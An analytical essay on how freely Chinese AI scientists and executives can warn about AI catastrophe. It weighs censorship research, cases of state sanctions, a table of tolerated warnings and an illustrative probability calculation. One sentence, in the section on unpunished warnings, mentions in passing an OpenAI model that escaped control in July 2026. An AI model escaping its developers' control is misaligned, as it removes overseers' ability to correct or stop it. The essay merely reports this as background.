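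Logogram's evidence suggests that scientists other than Zeng and Yao can also warn about AI within China. Zeng's and Yao's own warnings may reveal less about what people can say at home, because officials may find them useful abroad, where both are already trusted. Most of the statements Logogram collected were in Chinese and on Chinese platforms, and many came from speeches to entirely Chinese audiences. One was by Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research in China, at the Wuzhen conference in 2022. He said that people had expected to lose control of robots only when machines approached human intelligence, but "we have already lost control" while machines were still rudimentary. He meant unreliable neural networks and deepfakes, not extinction.

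The scientists' careers show that asking for a pause or talking about extinction does not automatically end a person's standing with the state. But these men were eminent before they spoke, and MIRI was looking for encouraging statements. If an obscure lecturer lost a promotion for similar remarks, foreign researchers would probably never hear of it. The pause that Zeng and Huang supported also would not have stopped any Chinese company.

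### Jack Ma's speech

Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, gave the speech that Chinese entrepreneurs remember best. In Shanghai on 24 October 2020, he accused Chinese banks of thinking like pawnshops and regulators of holding back innovation with outdated methods. His financial technology company, Ant Group, was days away from what would have been the largest stock market listing in history, worth more than US$34 billion. Regulators summoned Ma on 2 November, and the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing the next day. In April 2021 the competition authority fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan.

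Ma had been one of the most talkative businessmen in China, but after the speech he largely stopped commenting on policy in public. Yaqiu Wang's description of a "five-year disappearance from public view" is too strong, because he appeared in a video for rural teachers in January 2021 and attended Xi's televised meeting with entrepreneurs in February 2025.

Officials never announced that they were punishing Ma for the speech. The exchange said regulatory changes might prevent Ant from meeting the conditions for listing. Regulators also had real reasons to worry about Ant, which arranged enormous numbers of consumer loans while banks carried most of the risk. But they had approved the listing only days before Ma spoke, and their sudden reversal is hard to explain unless the speech was at least part of the reason. The fine is harder to connect to the speech, since the government was tightening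 control over many internet companies by then.

Ma attacked regulators and wanted looser rules for a business where he had a fortune at stake. Executives who warn that AI is dangerous usually want more rules, or at least accept them. What happened to Ma therefore gives founders a reason to avoid quarrelling with regulators, but only indirectly a reason to avoid talking about AI catastrophe.

### Lao Dongyan and the internet ID

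Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua, has criticised the state's use of technology since 2019, when she objected to facial recognition in the Beijing subway. In May 2022 censors deleted her post about surveillance of citizens under China's zero-COVID policy. Two days later she posted a call for laws to limit such surveillance, as FORUM-ASIA (2022), an Asian human rights network, recorded. That September, a month before a Party congress, someone emptied her Weibo account, which had more than 400,000 followers. Stella Chen reported for the South China Morning Post that it was unclear who had done it or why.

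The clearest case came in August 2024, after the government proposed a national internet ID, a single official identity for logging in to many apps. Lao warned on Weibo that it would greatly increase state control. Biometric Update's *China censors online criticism of digital ID plan* called her the most prominent victim of the censorship that followed. Yaqiu Wang adds that the authorities suspended her account and state media attacked her.

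Censors also removed criticism of the plan by two other professors, Huang Yusheng of Tsinghua and Shen Kui of Peking University. The U.S.-Asia Law Institute's *This Week in Asian Law* reports a permanent Weibo ban only for Huang. Censors deleted similar criticism by three people within a short time, so they were almost certainly reacting to what the professors said about the plan.

By mid-2025 Lao was posting on Weibo again, and the portal NetEase republished her account of a fake invitation to a United Nations meeting, identifying her as a Tsinghua law professor. The state had deleted her writing and temporarily cut her off from her audience, but she kept her job.

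Like the AI scientists, Lao warned about a danger from technology, but the danger she described was the government's own power. The internet ID was also a specific plan that officials wanted to carry out. Someone who warns about superintelligence in general terms accuses no Chinese official of anything. An executive who said that the government's AI plans would cause a loss of control would be in a position closer to Lao's than to Zeng's.

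### The travel ban on Manus executives

The Manus case involved no speech. Manus, which makes an AI agent, had moved its base from China to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it. Yaqiu Wang reports that the authorities barred its executives from leaving China during the investigation and eventually blocked the deal on national security grounds.

The travel ban is clearly linked to the sale, because it was part of the investigation. The case shows how much power the state has over founders even after their companies move abroad, and a founder deciding whether to sign a foreign open letter might well remember it. But the case doesn't show which opinions are forbidden, and it shouldn't count as a punishment for speech.

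### What censors look for

The best evidence on what Chinese censors delete comes from political science. *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) compared the theory that censors remove criticism of the state with the theory that they remove posts connected with collective action, such as protests, whether or not the posts are critical.

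In the first half of 2011 the researchers' software copied posts from 1,382 Chinese websites before censors could remove them, then repeatedly checked which ones had disappeared. It collected about 3.7 million posts on 85 topics, ranging from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to an online video game. The researchers analysed a random sample of about 127,000. Censors deleted around 13% of posts overall.

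Online discussion usually comes in bursts after an event. King and colleagues identified 87 bursts and compared the percentage of posts deleted during each one with the percentage deleted on the same topic at other times. The deletion rate rose by an average of 27 percentage points during bursts about events with potential for collective action. It fell by an average of 1 point for government policies and 4 points for other news. Censors also heavily suppressed pornography and criticism of themselves.

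After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, a false rumour that iodised salt protects against radiation sent crowds to the shops in Zhejiang province. Although the rumour had nothing to do with politics, censors deleted many posts about it, apparently because it was getting people to act together without the government's direction.

*Reverse-engineering censorship in China* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2014) describes an experiment the researchers then ran because they could not see posts that websites had blocked before publication. They opened accounts on 100 social media sites and submitted 1,200 posts written for the experiment, randomly varying whether each post was about a collective action event and whether it supported or opposed the government. Writing about such an event raised the chance of censorship by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points. Whether the post supported or opposed the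 government made almost no difference.

These results suggest that talk of human extinction would usually escape censorship, because it rarely gives people a reason to protest and the AI it describes as dangerous is often American. Predictions of mass unemployment, such as Chen Deli's, are more sensitive because people who have lost their jobs can protest together.

### Later work on censorship

Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, pointed out that many of the posts in the 2013 study coincided with official consultations, when the government had asked the public to criticise its proposals. Tolerating criticism they asked for does not prove that officials tolerate uninvited criticism. After re-examining the data, Gueorguiev and Malesky accepted a more cautious version of the original claim. Their objection also applies to Zeng's interview, which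 appeared soon after the CAC had asked for comments on its AI rules.

Censorship also depends on the type of criticism. In a survey experiment for *Dilemma of Criticism*, Shao (2018) had about 60 media professionals judge examples. They tended to block challenges to the Party's leading role and tolerate complaints about the government's provision of public services. Text that combined the two was far more likely to be censored. By this logic, an executive could complain that AI safety rules are too weak, but would risk censorship by blaming one-party rule.

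A third qualification matters most for executives. Gallagher and Miller (2021), in *Who not what*, studied leaked documents from a social media company to find out which users it reported to the government. They concluded that control often depends more on who is posting than on the content, and that the Party tries to limit influential people outside its own organisations. Lao, with her large following, fits this description, as would a famous founder who began campaigning publicly on AI risk. Zhou also has a large audience, but his official advisory seat and his company's work for the state may explain why his influence seemed less threatening.

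King and colleagues warned that they could not measure self-censorship, threats or arrests. This is a serious gap because the constraint explanation is mainly about what executives decide not to say. The researchers' data are also from 2011 and 2013, and the controls have since tightened.

### The censored articles about AI

The studies also help in judging the AI articles that Yaqiu Wang reports as censored. The articles about foreign AI tools and China's isolation questioned government policy. The censorship of those about the quality of creative work is more surprising, because that complaint is not about the government or its plans. Wang gives no names or titles for the articles, and searches for the originals found nothing, so it is unclear how many there were, what else they said, and whether platforms or officials removed them. No further penalty for the writers is known.

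Even a confirmed deletion can be an accident. In the 2013 experiment, 66 of the 100 sites held at least some posts for automatic review. The filters caught 40% of the researchers' submissions, and 63% of those never appeared, so review blocked about a quarter of all submissions. The filters caught slightly more posts supporting the government than opposing it, because they reacted to keywords that both sides used.

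Such errors have continued. The advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC 2026) reports in its July digest of censorship cases that a platform apparently blocked a Communist Youth League video celebrating the Party's anniversary. A complaint about AI art may therefore have been deleted because officials object to such complaints, or just because it happened to contain a blocked word.

### Campaigns against pessimism

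In December 2023, after these studies, the CAC targeted pessimism itself for the first time, in a campaign mainly about short videos, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s online censors target short videos, artificial intelligence and ‘pessimism’*. Confino (2023), in *China’s fears over the economy and its Gen Z ‘lying flat’*, linked this to official worries about the economy and about young people who had given up on ambition.

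On 22 September 2025, the CAC began a broader campaign, planned to last two months, telling platforms to act against the "malicious incitement of negative emotions", including excessive pessimism. The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, argues that the vagueness is deliberate, because platforms and writers who don't know where the limits are will be more careful than any precise rule would make them. If so, the campaign could discourage warnings about AI without anyone deleting one.

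The campaign's reported targets were closer to daily life. Global Voices' *China’s Cyberspace Administration is suppressing ‘pessimistic and negative sentiments’ online* (2025) describes a widely shared list that included family trauma, hostility between men and women, and mockery of bosses. Shijie Wang's *Beijing’s War on ‘Negative Energy’* (2025) adds frustration over youth unemployment, and The Independent reported that the campaign covered gloomy comments on the economy. Index on Censorship's *China is punishing online influencers for spreading doom and gloom* (2025) reports that the authorities also temporarily removed Zhang Xuefeng, who gives advice on education, from social media. None of these accounts mentions warnings about AI.

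Zhang Peng signed the superintelligence statement and Chen gave his Wuzhen speech during those two months. Neither is known to have suffered for it, even though Chen's subject overlapped with the campaign's concern about jobs. The campaign may have been one reason why Guangming Net left out his warning. These cases are only a rough test, though, because the campaign was aimed mainly at social media, short videos and livestreams, and a speech at a government conference was not an obvious target.

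The CAC's 2026 campaigns don't fill the gap. The February campaign again targeted negative sentiments. The one that began in April dealt with AI-generated content, including low-grade material that officials call "digital swill", not with opinions about AI's dangers.

### No known punishment for warning of catastrophe

No one in China is known to have lost a job, an account or their freedom for warning that AI could escape control or threaten humanity. HRIC's July 2026 digest includes censorship relating to a plane crash, a dam failure and floods, but none relating to such warnings, although that was the month of OpenAI's escaped model. One month's selection is not conclusive, but the arrest of a well-known scientist or executive over AI risk would probably have attracted attention abroad.

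Censors have also left some alarming material alone. In April 2025 The Paper and Sina Finance, two large Chinese news sites, carried an article on *AI 2027*, an American scenario in which AI may wipe out humanity. The headline announced a doomsday timetable, but the article's timeline left out everything about China, including the race with the United States. The writer or an editor evidently thought Chinese politics was riskier to publish than a scenario of human extinction.

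The lack of known punishments is still only moderate evidence that people are free to speak. Few prominent people in China have given such warnings, and most of them held official positions or were writing with others who did. If an executive decided not to give a speech after thinking about Jack Ma, there would also be no record of it.

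## What the tolerated statements show about the limits on speech

No executive is known to have been sanctioned for any of the warnings on record. The table compares seven warnings with Eric Xu's remark, which was more an argument for speed.

| Case | Position | Kind of statement | Technology blamed | Venue | Compared with official line | Commercial interest | Sanction found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
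| Zhou Hongyi, February 2023 | Founder of 360, CPPCC member | Describes a danger | ChatGPT | Press, occasion unknown | Went well beyond it | Strong: security products, planned chatbot | None |
| Zhang Yaqin, 2023–24 | Former president of Baidu, professor | Danger and safeguards | AI in general | Joint statements, university website | Went beyond it | Little | None |
| Zhang Peng, March 2024 | Chief executive of Zhipu | Safeguards, some stopping | AI in general | Scientists' meeting in Beijing | Partly matched | Against his interest | None |
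| Zhang Peng, October 2025 | Chief executive of Zhipu | Calls for a stop | Superintelligence, whoever builds it | American open letter | Went beyond it | Against his interest, but not soon | None |
| Chen Deli, November 2025 | Senior researcher at DeepSeek | Describes social upheaval | AI in general | Government conference | Close | Mixed | None |
| Tang Jie, July 2026 | Founder of Zhipu, professor | Mild warning and safeguards | Advanced AI, including Zhipu's | Published letter to staff | Close | Mixed: he was also promoting Zhipu's plans | None |
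| Eric Xu, September 2026 | Rotating chairman of Huawei | Accepts there may be a danger, suggests more speed | The most advanced American models | Company conference | Close | Strong: AI equipment | None |
| Zhou Hongyi, October 2026 | Founder of 360 | Danger and safeguards | AI agents, including some at 360 | Press interview | Slightly beyond it | Strong: security agents | None |

The differences among these statements rule out some simple explanations for the lack of sanctions. Chen and Tang were talking about the kind of AI their own companies build, so an executive doesn't have to blame the Americans. Zhou went well past any known official text in February 2023, which shows that executives don't have to wait for officials to say the same thing first. The red lines Zhang Peng signed would restrict Zhipu's own models, so a warning doesn't have to be good for business.

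But every speaker was prominent or represented a prominent company, and none of them criticised a Chinese official or policy. The cases therefore can't show whether prominence or the absence of such criticism affected how the speakers were treated. The treatment of an unknown founder who accused the government of endangering the public with its AI targets would be a much better test, but no such case has come to light.

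### Little worry and wide limits

Chinese executives may be free to say almost anything about AI catastrophe, and may stay quiet because they aren't worried. The best argument for this is that people in China also seem calm in private. Nathan Labenz, an American podcaster, spent two weeks there in July 2026 talking to researchers, company leaders and ordinary residents. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, he describes asking a professor who had published extensively on AI safety whether colleagues discuss their estimates of the probability of doom over lunch. The professor said no, and wondered whether Americans really did.

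Some of this calm may come from confidence that people can control AI. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, cited a survey taken after ChatGPT's release. Chinese respondents thought AGI might pose an existential risk but wanted it developed anyway because they considered the risks largely controllable. Tse linked the general optimism to the experience of people like his parents, who were born around the 1960s and have seen income per person grow more than 140-fold. An executive who shared these views could believe a catastrophe was possible and still see no need to warn about it.

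Concordia also publishes safety scores for 47 leading AI models, in Chinese as well as English. The scores cover loss of control, and Labenz saw no sign that the organisation had trouble publishing them.

The main objection is that people in China also have reasons to hide their worries. When Labenz asked the same professor whether colleagues read *AI 2027*, the American scenario of AI catastrophe, the professor said it was "too political". The scenario depicts a race between the United States and China, so the professor may have been avoiding a risky subject, or may just have found the scenario unscientific. Companies can also be concerned without saying so. Lee writes that DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for the risks of the most advanced AI but doesn't publish the results.

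The silence of DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has at least two possible causes: the official order restricting DeepSeek's contact with the media, and his own reticence. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, cites only one unnamed person for the order. By February 2025, Liang had not spoken to any media since July 2024, six months before DeepSeek became famous. A former employer described him as "low-key and introverted", so the order may only have made an existing habit compulsory.

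### Warnings allowed, criticism and demands forbidden

The limit might be narrower, so that executives can describe a danger but cannot attack policy or demand that development stop. The evidence that the state punishes attacks on policy, such as Lao Dongyan's criticism of the internet ID, is much stronger than the evidence that it punishes demands to stop development.

Chinese versions of American writing on AI show a similar pattern. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* reports that Wall Street News, a Chinese financial news provider, published almost all of an essay by Dario Amodei on the dangers of powerful AI but left out the paragraph that singled out the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) as a threat. It also reports that a headhunting firm's translation replaced "CCP" with "large state entities". Individual editors and translators probably decided on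 these changes themselves, because the originals are freely available and some Chinese outlets openly discuss the passages about China. They evidently thought it riskier to print criticism of the Party than a long argument about AI catastrophe.

Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek made the same choice when he broke off his passage about communism but kept his description of a self-destructive arms race. Zhang reports that Liu's essay was still online five days later and that state-owned Yicai had covered it sympathetically. Blaming the Americans may have helped him. He wrote that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies.

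Nobody in China is known to have suffered for demanding that AI development slow down, although the foreign ministry's attack on Amodei's proposal suggests that such a demand would also be risky. Zeng Yi and Huang Tiejun signed the pause letter and kept their positions, and Zhang Peng went on running Zhipu after he signed the superintelligence statement. In the People's Daily interview that China Daily republished, Zeng went beyond his general appeal to slow down, saying that training AI with human feedback would probably fail for superintelligence and that developers shouldn't lower their guardrails to protect a model's abilities.

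These demands were easier to tolerate than they might seem. The editor's note above Zeng's interview said the superintelligence letter asked for a "temporary" prohibition, although the letter sets conditions rather than a time limit. Zeng said that countries with advanced AI had a greater responsibility to prevent reckless development, and he praised China's own proposals for global governance. Zhang Peng's signature was also easy to miss. The Future of Life Institute announced almost 65,000 signatures in its newsletter and listed "Peng Zhang" among AI company executives without naming his employer.

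Labenz says the Chinese state has also delayed AI, stopping companies from launching models like ChatGPT for about six months in 2023 while it wrote standards. Zhou Bowen, who led AI at the e-commerce company JD.com and now heads the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, has argued since 2024 that safety and capability should advance at the same rate. He calls this the "AI-45° Law", after the angle of the line on a graph where the two rise equally. Labenz thinks safety in China visibly lags behind capability, and found that people in Chinese AI mostly agree. Taken literally, Zhou Bowen's principle would require developers to wait for safety to catch up, but he presents it as a call for balance.

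A person can therefore ask for more caution, and even a pause, without attacking the government. Any limit on such demands probably applies to an executive who wants China to stop while its rivals continue, or who calls the government's targets reckless.

### Protection by status

The authorities may have tolerated these warnings because they trusted the speakers. Official bodies have given important roles to people who talk about catastrophe, which supports this reading. The Carnegie Endowment describes the China AI Safety & Development Association as a platform for experts who already had strong government connections, including Fu Ying, Andrew Yao and the State Council adviser Xue Lan. According to MIRI, Xue, Yao and Zeng have all expressed concern about the deadly potential of superhuman AI. Such people and officials know each other well enough that the speakers can judge what they can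 say and the officials don't suspect a political campaign.

Several of the executives had similar advantages. Zhou had his advisory seat, Tang was a Tsinghua professor, and Chen was representing a national success at a government event. An official seat also gives its holder an occasion to speak. Lawfare reports that Liu Qingfeng, founder of the voice-technology company iFlytek and a member of China's national legislature, used the legislature's 2025 meeting to propose insurance against AI-related unemployment.

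He may not have needed protection, though, because unemployment caused by AI was already an accepted subject for debate. Geopolitechs describes a vigorous argument among Chinese scholars and media over how bad the job losses will be. In November, Study Times, the newspaper of the Party's main training school for officials, published an article on the subject by a researcher at a think tank under the national planning agency.

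Status also doesn't reliably protect speakers. It didn't protect Jack Ma, and the authorities may worry more about a famous person with an independent following than about an obscure one. These cases can't show how much status matters, because journalists seldom report what obscure executives say. Liu Shengyu, who has no known official role, is the closest to an ordinary employee, but he works for DeepSeek.

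RealAI, the security company whose chief executive signed the Beijing red lines, is a weak test of whether less protected companies can issue such warnings. It is much smaller than Huawei or DeepSeek, but Logogram identifies its chief scientist as Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research in China. Few Chinese scientists have more prestige to protect them. Zhang has said that if machines become more intelligent than people, "we will lose control over them", and that such machines should face restrictions.

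### Warnings that left no trace

The record might also be misleading because people outside China see only the warnings that got through. Large Chinese platforms such as WeChat, Weibo and Douyin now use AI to moderate posts, according to the Carnegie Endowment, because human reviewers couldn't keep up with more than a billion internet users. The software analyses a post's sentiment as well as its words and images. Yaqiu Wang says it can also identify posts likely to go viral before they spread. A founder's gloomy post could therefore disappear before a journalist or researcher copied it.

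Punishments can be just as hard to trace. Wang describes a man in Shanghai who went to a 2023 Halloween parade dressed as a surveillance camera. Witnesses saw police questioning him, but the public never learned what happened next. An executive summoned to talk with officials might never mention it.

However, this reading can explain any record, since its supporters can always assume the missing cases are hidden. It is also less convincing for severe punishments of prominent people, since reporters noticed the cases of Ma and Manus.

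### An illustrative calculation

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the known cases can establish. It gives a starting probability of 20% to each of the four readings above and to a fifth possibility, a blanket ban under which the authorities try to punish any executive who warns of catastrophe. The evidence is that five speakers (Zhou, Zhang Yaqin, Zhang Peng, Chen and Tang) gave warnings and none is known to have been punished. Each speaker counts once, however often he spoke.

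The third column contains a guess at how often a speaker whose warning became known would appear unpunished. Under a blanket ban, a speaker would appear unpunished only 30% of the time, either because enforcement was slow or because the sanction was well hidden. If the limits are wide, speakers would nearly always appear unpunished. The chance is almost as high if the authorities punish only demands and attacks on policy, because most of these speakers made neither. It is a little lower if speakers rely on their status for protection, because that protection might fail. If punishment is mostly hidden, speakers would usually appear unpunished whatever had happened to them.

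| Possibility | Starting probability | Chance that a known speaker looks unpunished | Probability after five speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket ban | 20% | 30% | 0.1% |
| Wide limits, little worry | 20% | 98% | 31.6% |
| Warnings allowed, attacks and demands not | 20% | 95% | 27.0% |
| Status protects | 20% | 90% | 20.6% |
| Punishment mostly hidden | 20% | 90% | 20.6% |

Each probability in the last column is the starting probability multiplied by the chance in the third column five times, once for each speaker, and then divided by the total for all five possibilities. Before the division, the result is 0.2 × 0.3⁵, or about 0.0005, for the blanket ban and 0.2 × 0.98⁵, or about 0.18, for wide limits. The total is about 0.57, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 100%.

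The tolerated statements make a blanket ban very unlikely. Even someone who began 80% sure of one, and split the other 20% equally among the alternatives, would end at a little over 1%. But wide limits and a ban only on demands and attacks started out equally likely and are still close, at 32% and 27%. More warnings of the same kind would separate them very slowly, because such warnings would be expected to go unpunished under either.

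An unpunished demand is more informative. Suppose Zhang Peng's signature on the superintelligence statement counts as a sixth case, and that under a ban on demands he would have had only a 50% chance of appearing unpunished. If the other chances stay the same, the probability of wide limits rises to about 38% and the probability of a ban on demands and attacks falls to 17%. But if officials probably never noticed the signature, or took it as a request for adequate safety, a 90% chance of appearing unpunished is more realistic. The probabilities are then 33% and 26%, so including the signature changes the estimates little.

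The calculation treats the five speakers as independent, but Zhang Peng and Tang work for the same company, and each tolerated warning may have encouraged the next. If the five count as only two independent cases, the probability of a blanket ban still falls, but only to 2.5%. If all five count but 70% of punished speakers looked untouched because their sanctions were hidden, the probability would be about 6%. The result against a blanket ban is therefore fairly robust, but the order of the other four possibilities depends mostly on the guesses.

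The calculation also ignores everyone who stayed silent. A feared rule would produce few speakers, but so would a lack of concern.

### Fear under vague rules

The absence of punishment is weak evidence that executives are unafraid, because a vague rule can silence people without being enforced. Suppose an executive expects a frank speech about AI catastrophe to bring publicity worth one million yuan, while losing a regulatory approval would cost the company one billion. The speech is worthwhile only if the chance of losing the approval is below one in a thousand. The real chance may be zero, but if unclear rules lead the executive to guess one in a hundred, the expected loss is ten million yuan and it makes sense to stay silent. Because the speech is never given, nobody is punished, and other executives never learn that it would have been safe.

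The CAC's campaign against "negative sentiments", which Jiang reported, leaves a lot of room for guesses about what will cause trouble. The people who speak under such a rule are mainly those who expect the least trouble or have already removed anything that might cause it. A more anxious colleague can learn very little from seeing them go unpunished.

Companies also have frequent chances to learn what officials dislike. Labenz reports that they deal with the CAC weekly and sometimes daily. An official could show displeasure with a remark by delaying an answer or asking an extra question, and the company would understand without any public sanction.

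This pressure may even affect how much executives worry about catastrophe. Lee argues that Chinese developers' most immediate worry is violating regulations, especially on politically sensitive content, because a violation could jeopardise their future business. Managers busy with compliance have less time to think about remote dangers. They could honestly say that they don't think much about losing control of AI, even though regulation is part of the reason.

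Concern about secrecy might also lead executives to stick to generalities, even if officials had no objection to the warning itself. Table.Media's *Tech race* (2025) reports, citing the Wall Street Journal, that in early 2025 Chinese authorities told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Officials feared that they might reveal confidential information about China's progress. The most convincing warning an executive could give would describe something alarming that the company's newest model had done, which is the kind of information the authorities wanted to protect.

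Some executives may stay quiet more out of deference to the government than fear. Labenz notes that Chinese companies promised at the Seoul summit to publish plans for managing severe risks, and never did. His best guess is that the companies and the government both consider setting standards the government's job, so a company that published its own would be overstepping. An executive with the same view might think it presumptuous to lecture the public about the fate of humanity.

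Little direct evidence shows which of these motives matters most. No survey of Chinese executives' fears about speaking is publicly known, nor is any leaked instruction to the media about covering AI catastrophe. Liu's aside about the censors is the clearest admission of self-censorship, but Liu is a researcher and was worried about his political theory.

### Control or leeway

Yaqiu Wang argues that the quiet in China reflects "control, not consent". In the United States, courts, journalists, campaigners and companies put pressure on AI policy. In China people may complain or give advice within limits, but the state has dismantled the independent groups that could turn complaints into pressure. Company leaders know that the state decides what AI is for and what limits apply to it, an attitude Wang calls "I know my place". Officials have made executives disappear before. Some returned quietly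 to work, while others went to prison or died in custody.

She is persuasive on why China has no organised resistance to AI. If people can't form a campaign, its absence doesn't show that they are content. Her argument is less convincing for executives, who already have money, an audience and journalists who want to interview them. She also assumes more than she shows about what founders would say if they could speak freely. Wang Xingxing, who runs the robot maker Unitree, tells every interviewer that he builds humanoid robots because it makes money. He may be hiding grander thoughts, or money may really be his reason.

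Yaqiu Wang also mentions a widely discussed court ruling that a company could not fire someone on the grounds that AI had taken over the work. The control she describes evidently allows public worry about jobs.

Logogram gives more weight to what people in China say, at least while the leadership is undecided and experts have "considerable leeway". But experts can also issue warnings out of vanity. Logogram suggests that some may want to join a global class of farsighted technologists, especially if their interest in safety is recent and shallow.

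If Logogram is right, warnings made since Xi's speech in July 2026 are safer to give than earlier ones but weaker evidence of what executives think. In early 2023 officials had said almost nothing about AI escaping control, so Zhou's forecasts were probably his own idea, whatever his commercial motives. An executive who has warned of loss of control since the speech may believe it or may just be following the leadership.

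The leeway should also shrink once the leadership makes up its mind. Beijing gave a fairly clear signal in September 2026 when it rejected an American-led slowdown. Zhou and Tang had not asked for a slowdown before then, and neither is known to have asked for one since. Zhang Peng is a better test, because he endorsed a prohibition on superintelligence while the official position was still unsettled. If he repeated the demand now and kept his post, that would be much stronger evidence of wide limits than his signature in 2025. If he stayed silent, he might be afraid, or he might have changed his mind as Zhipu moved closer to AI that trains itself.
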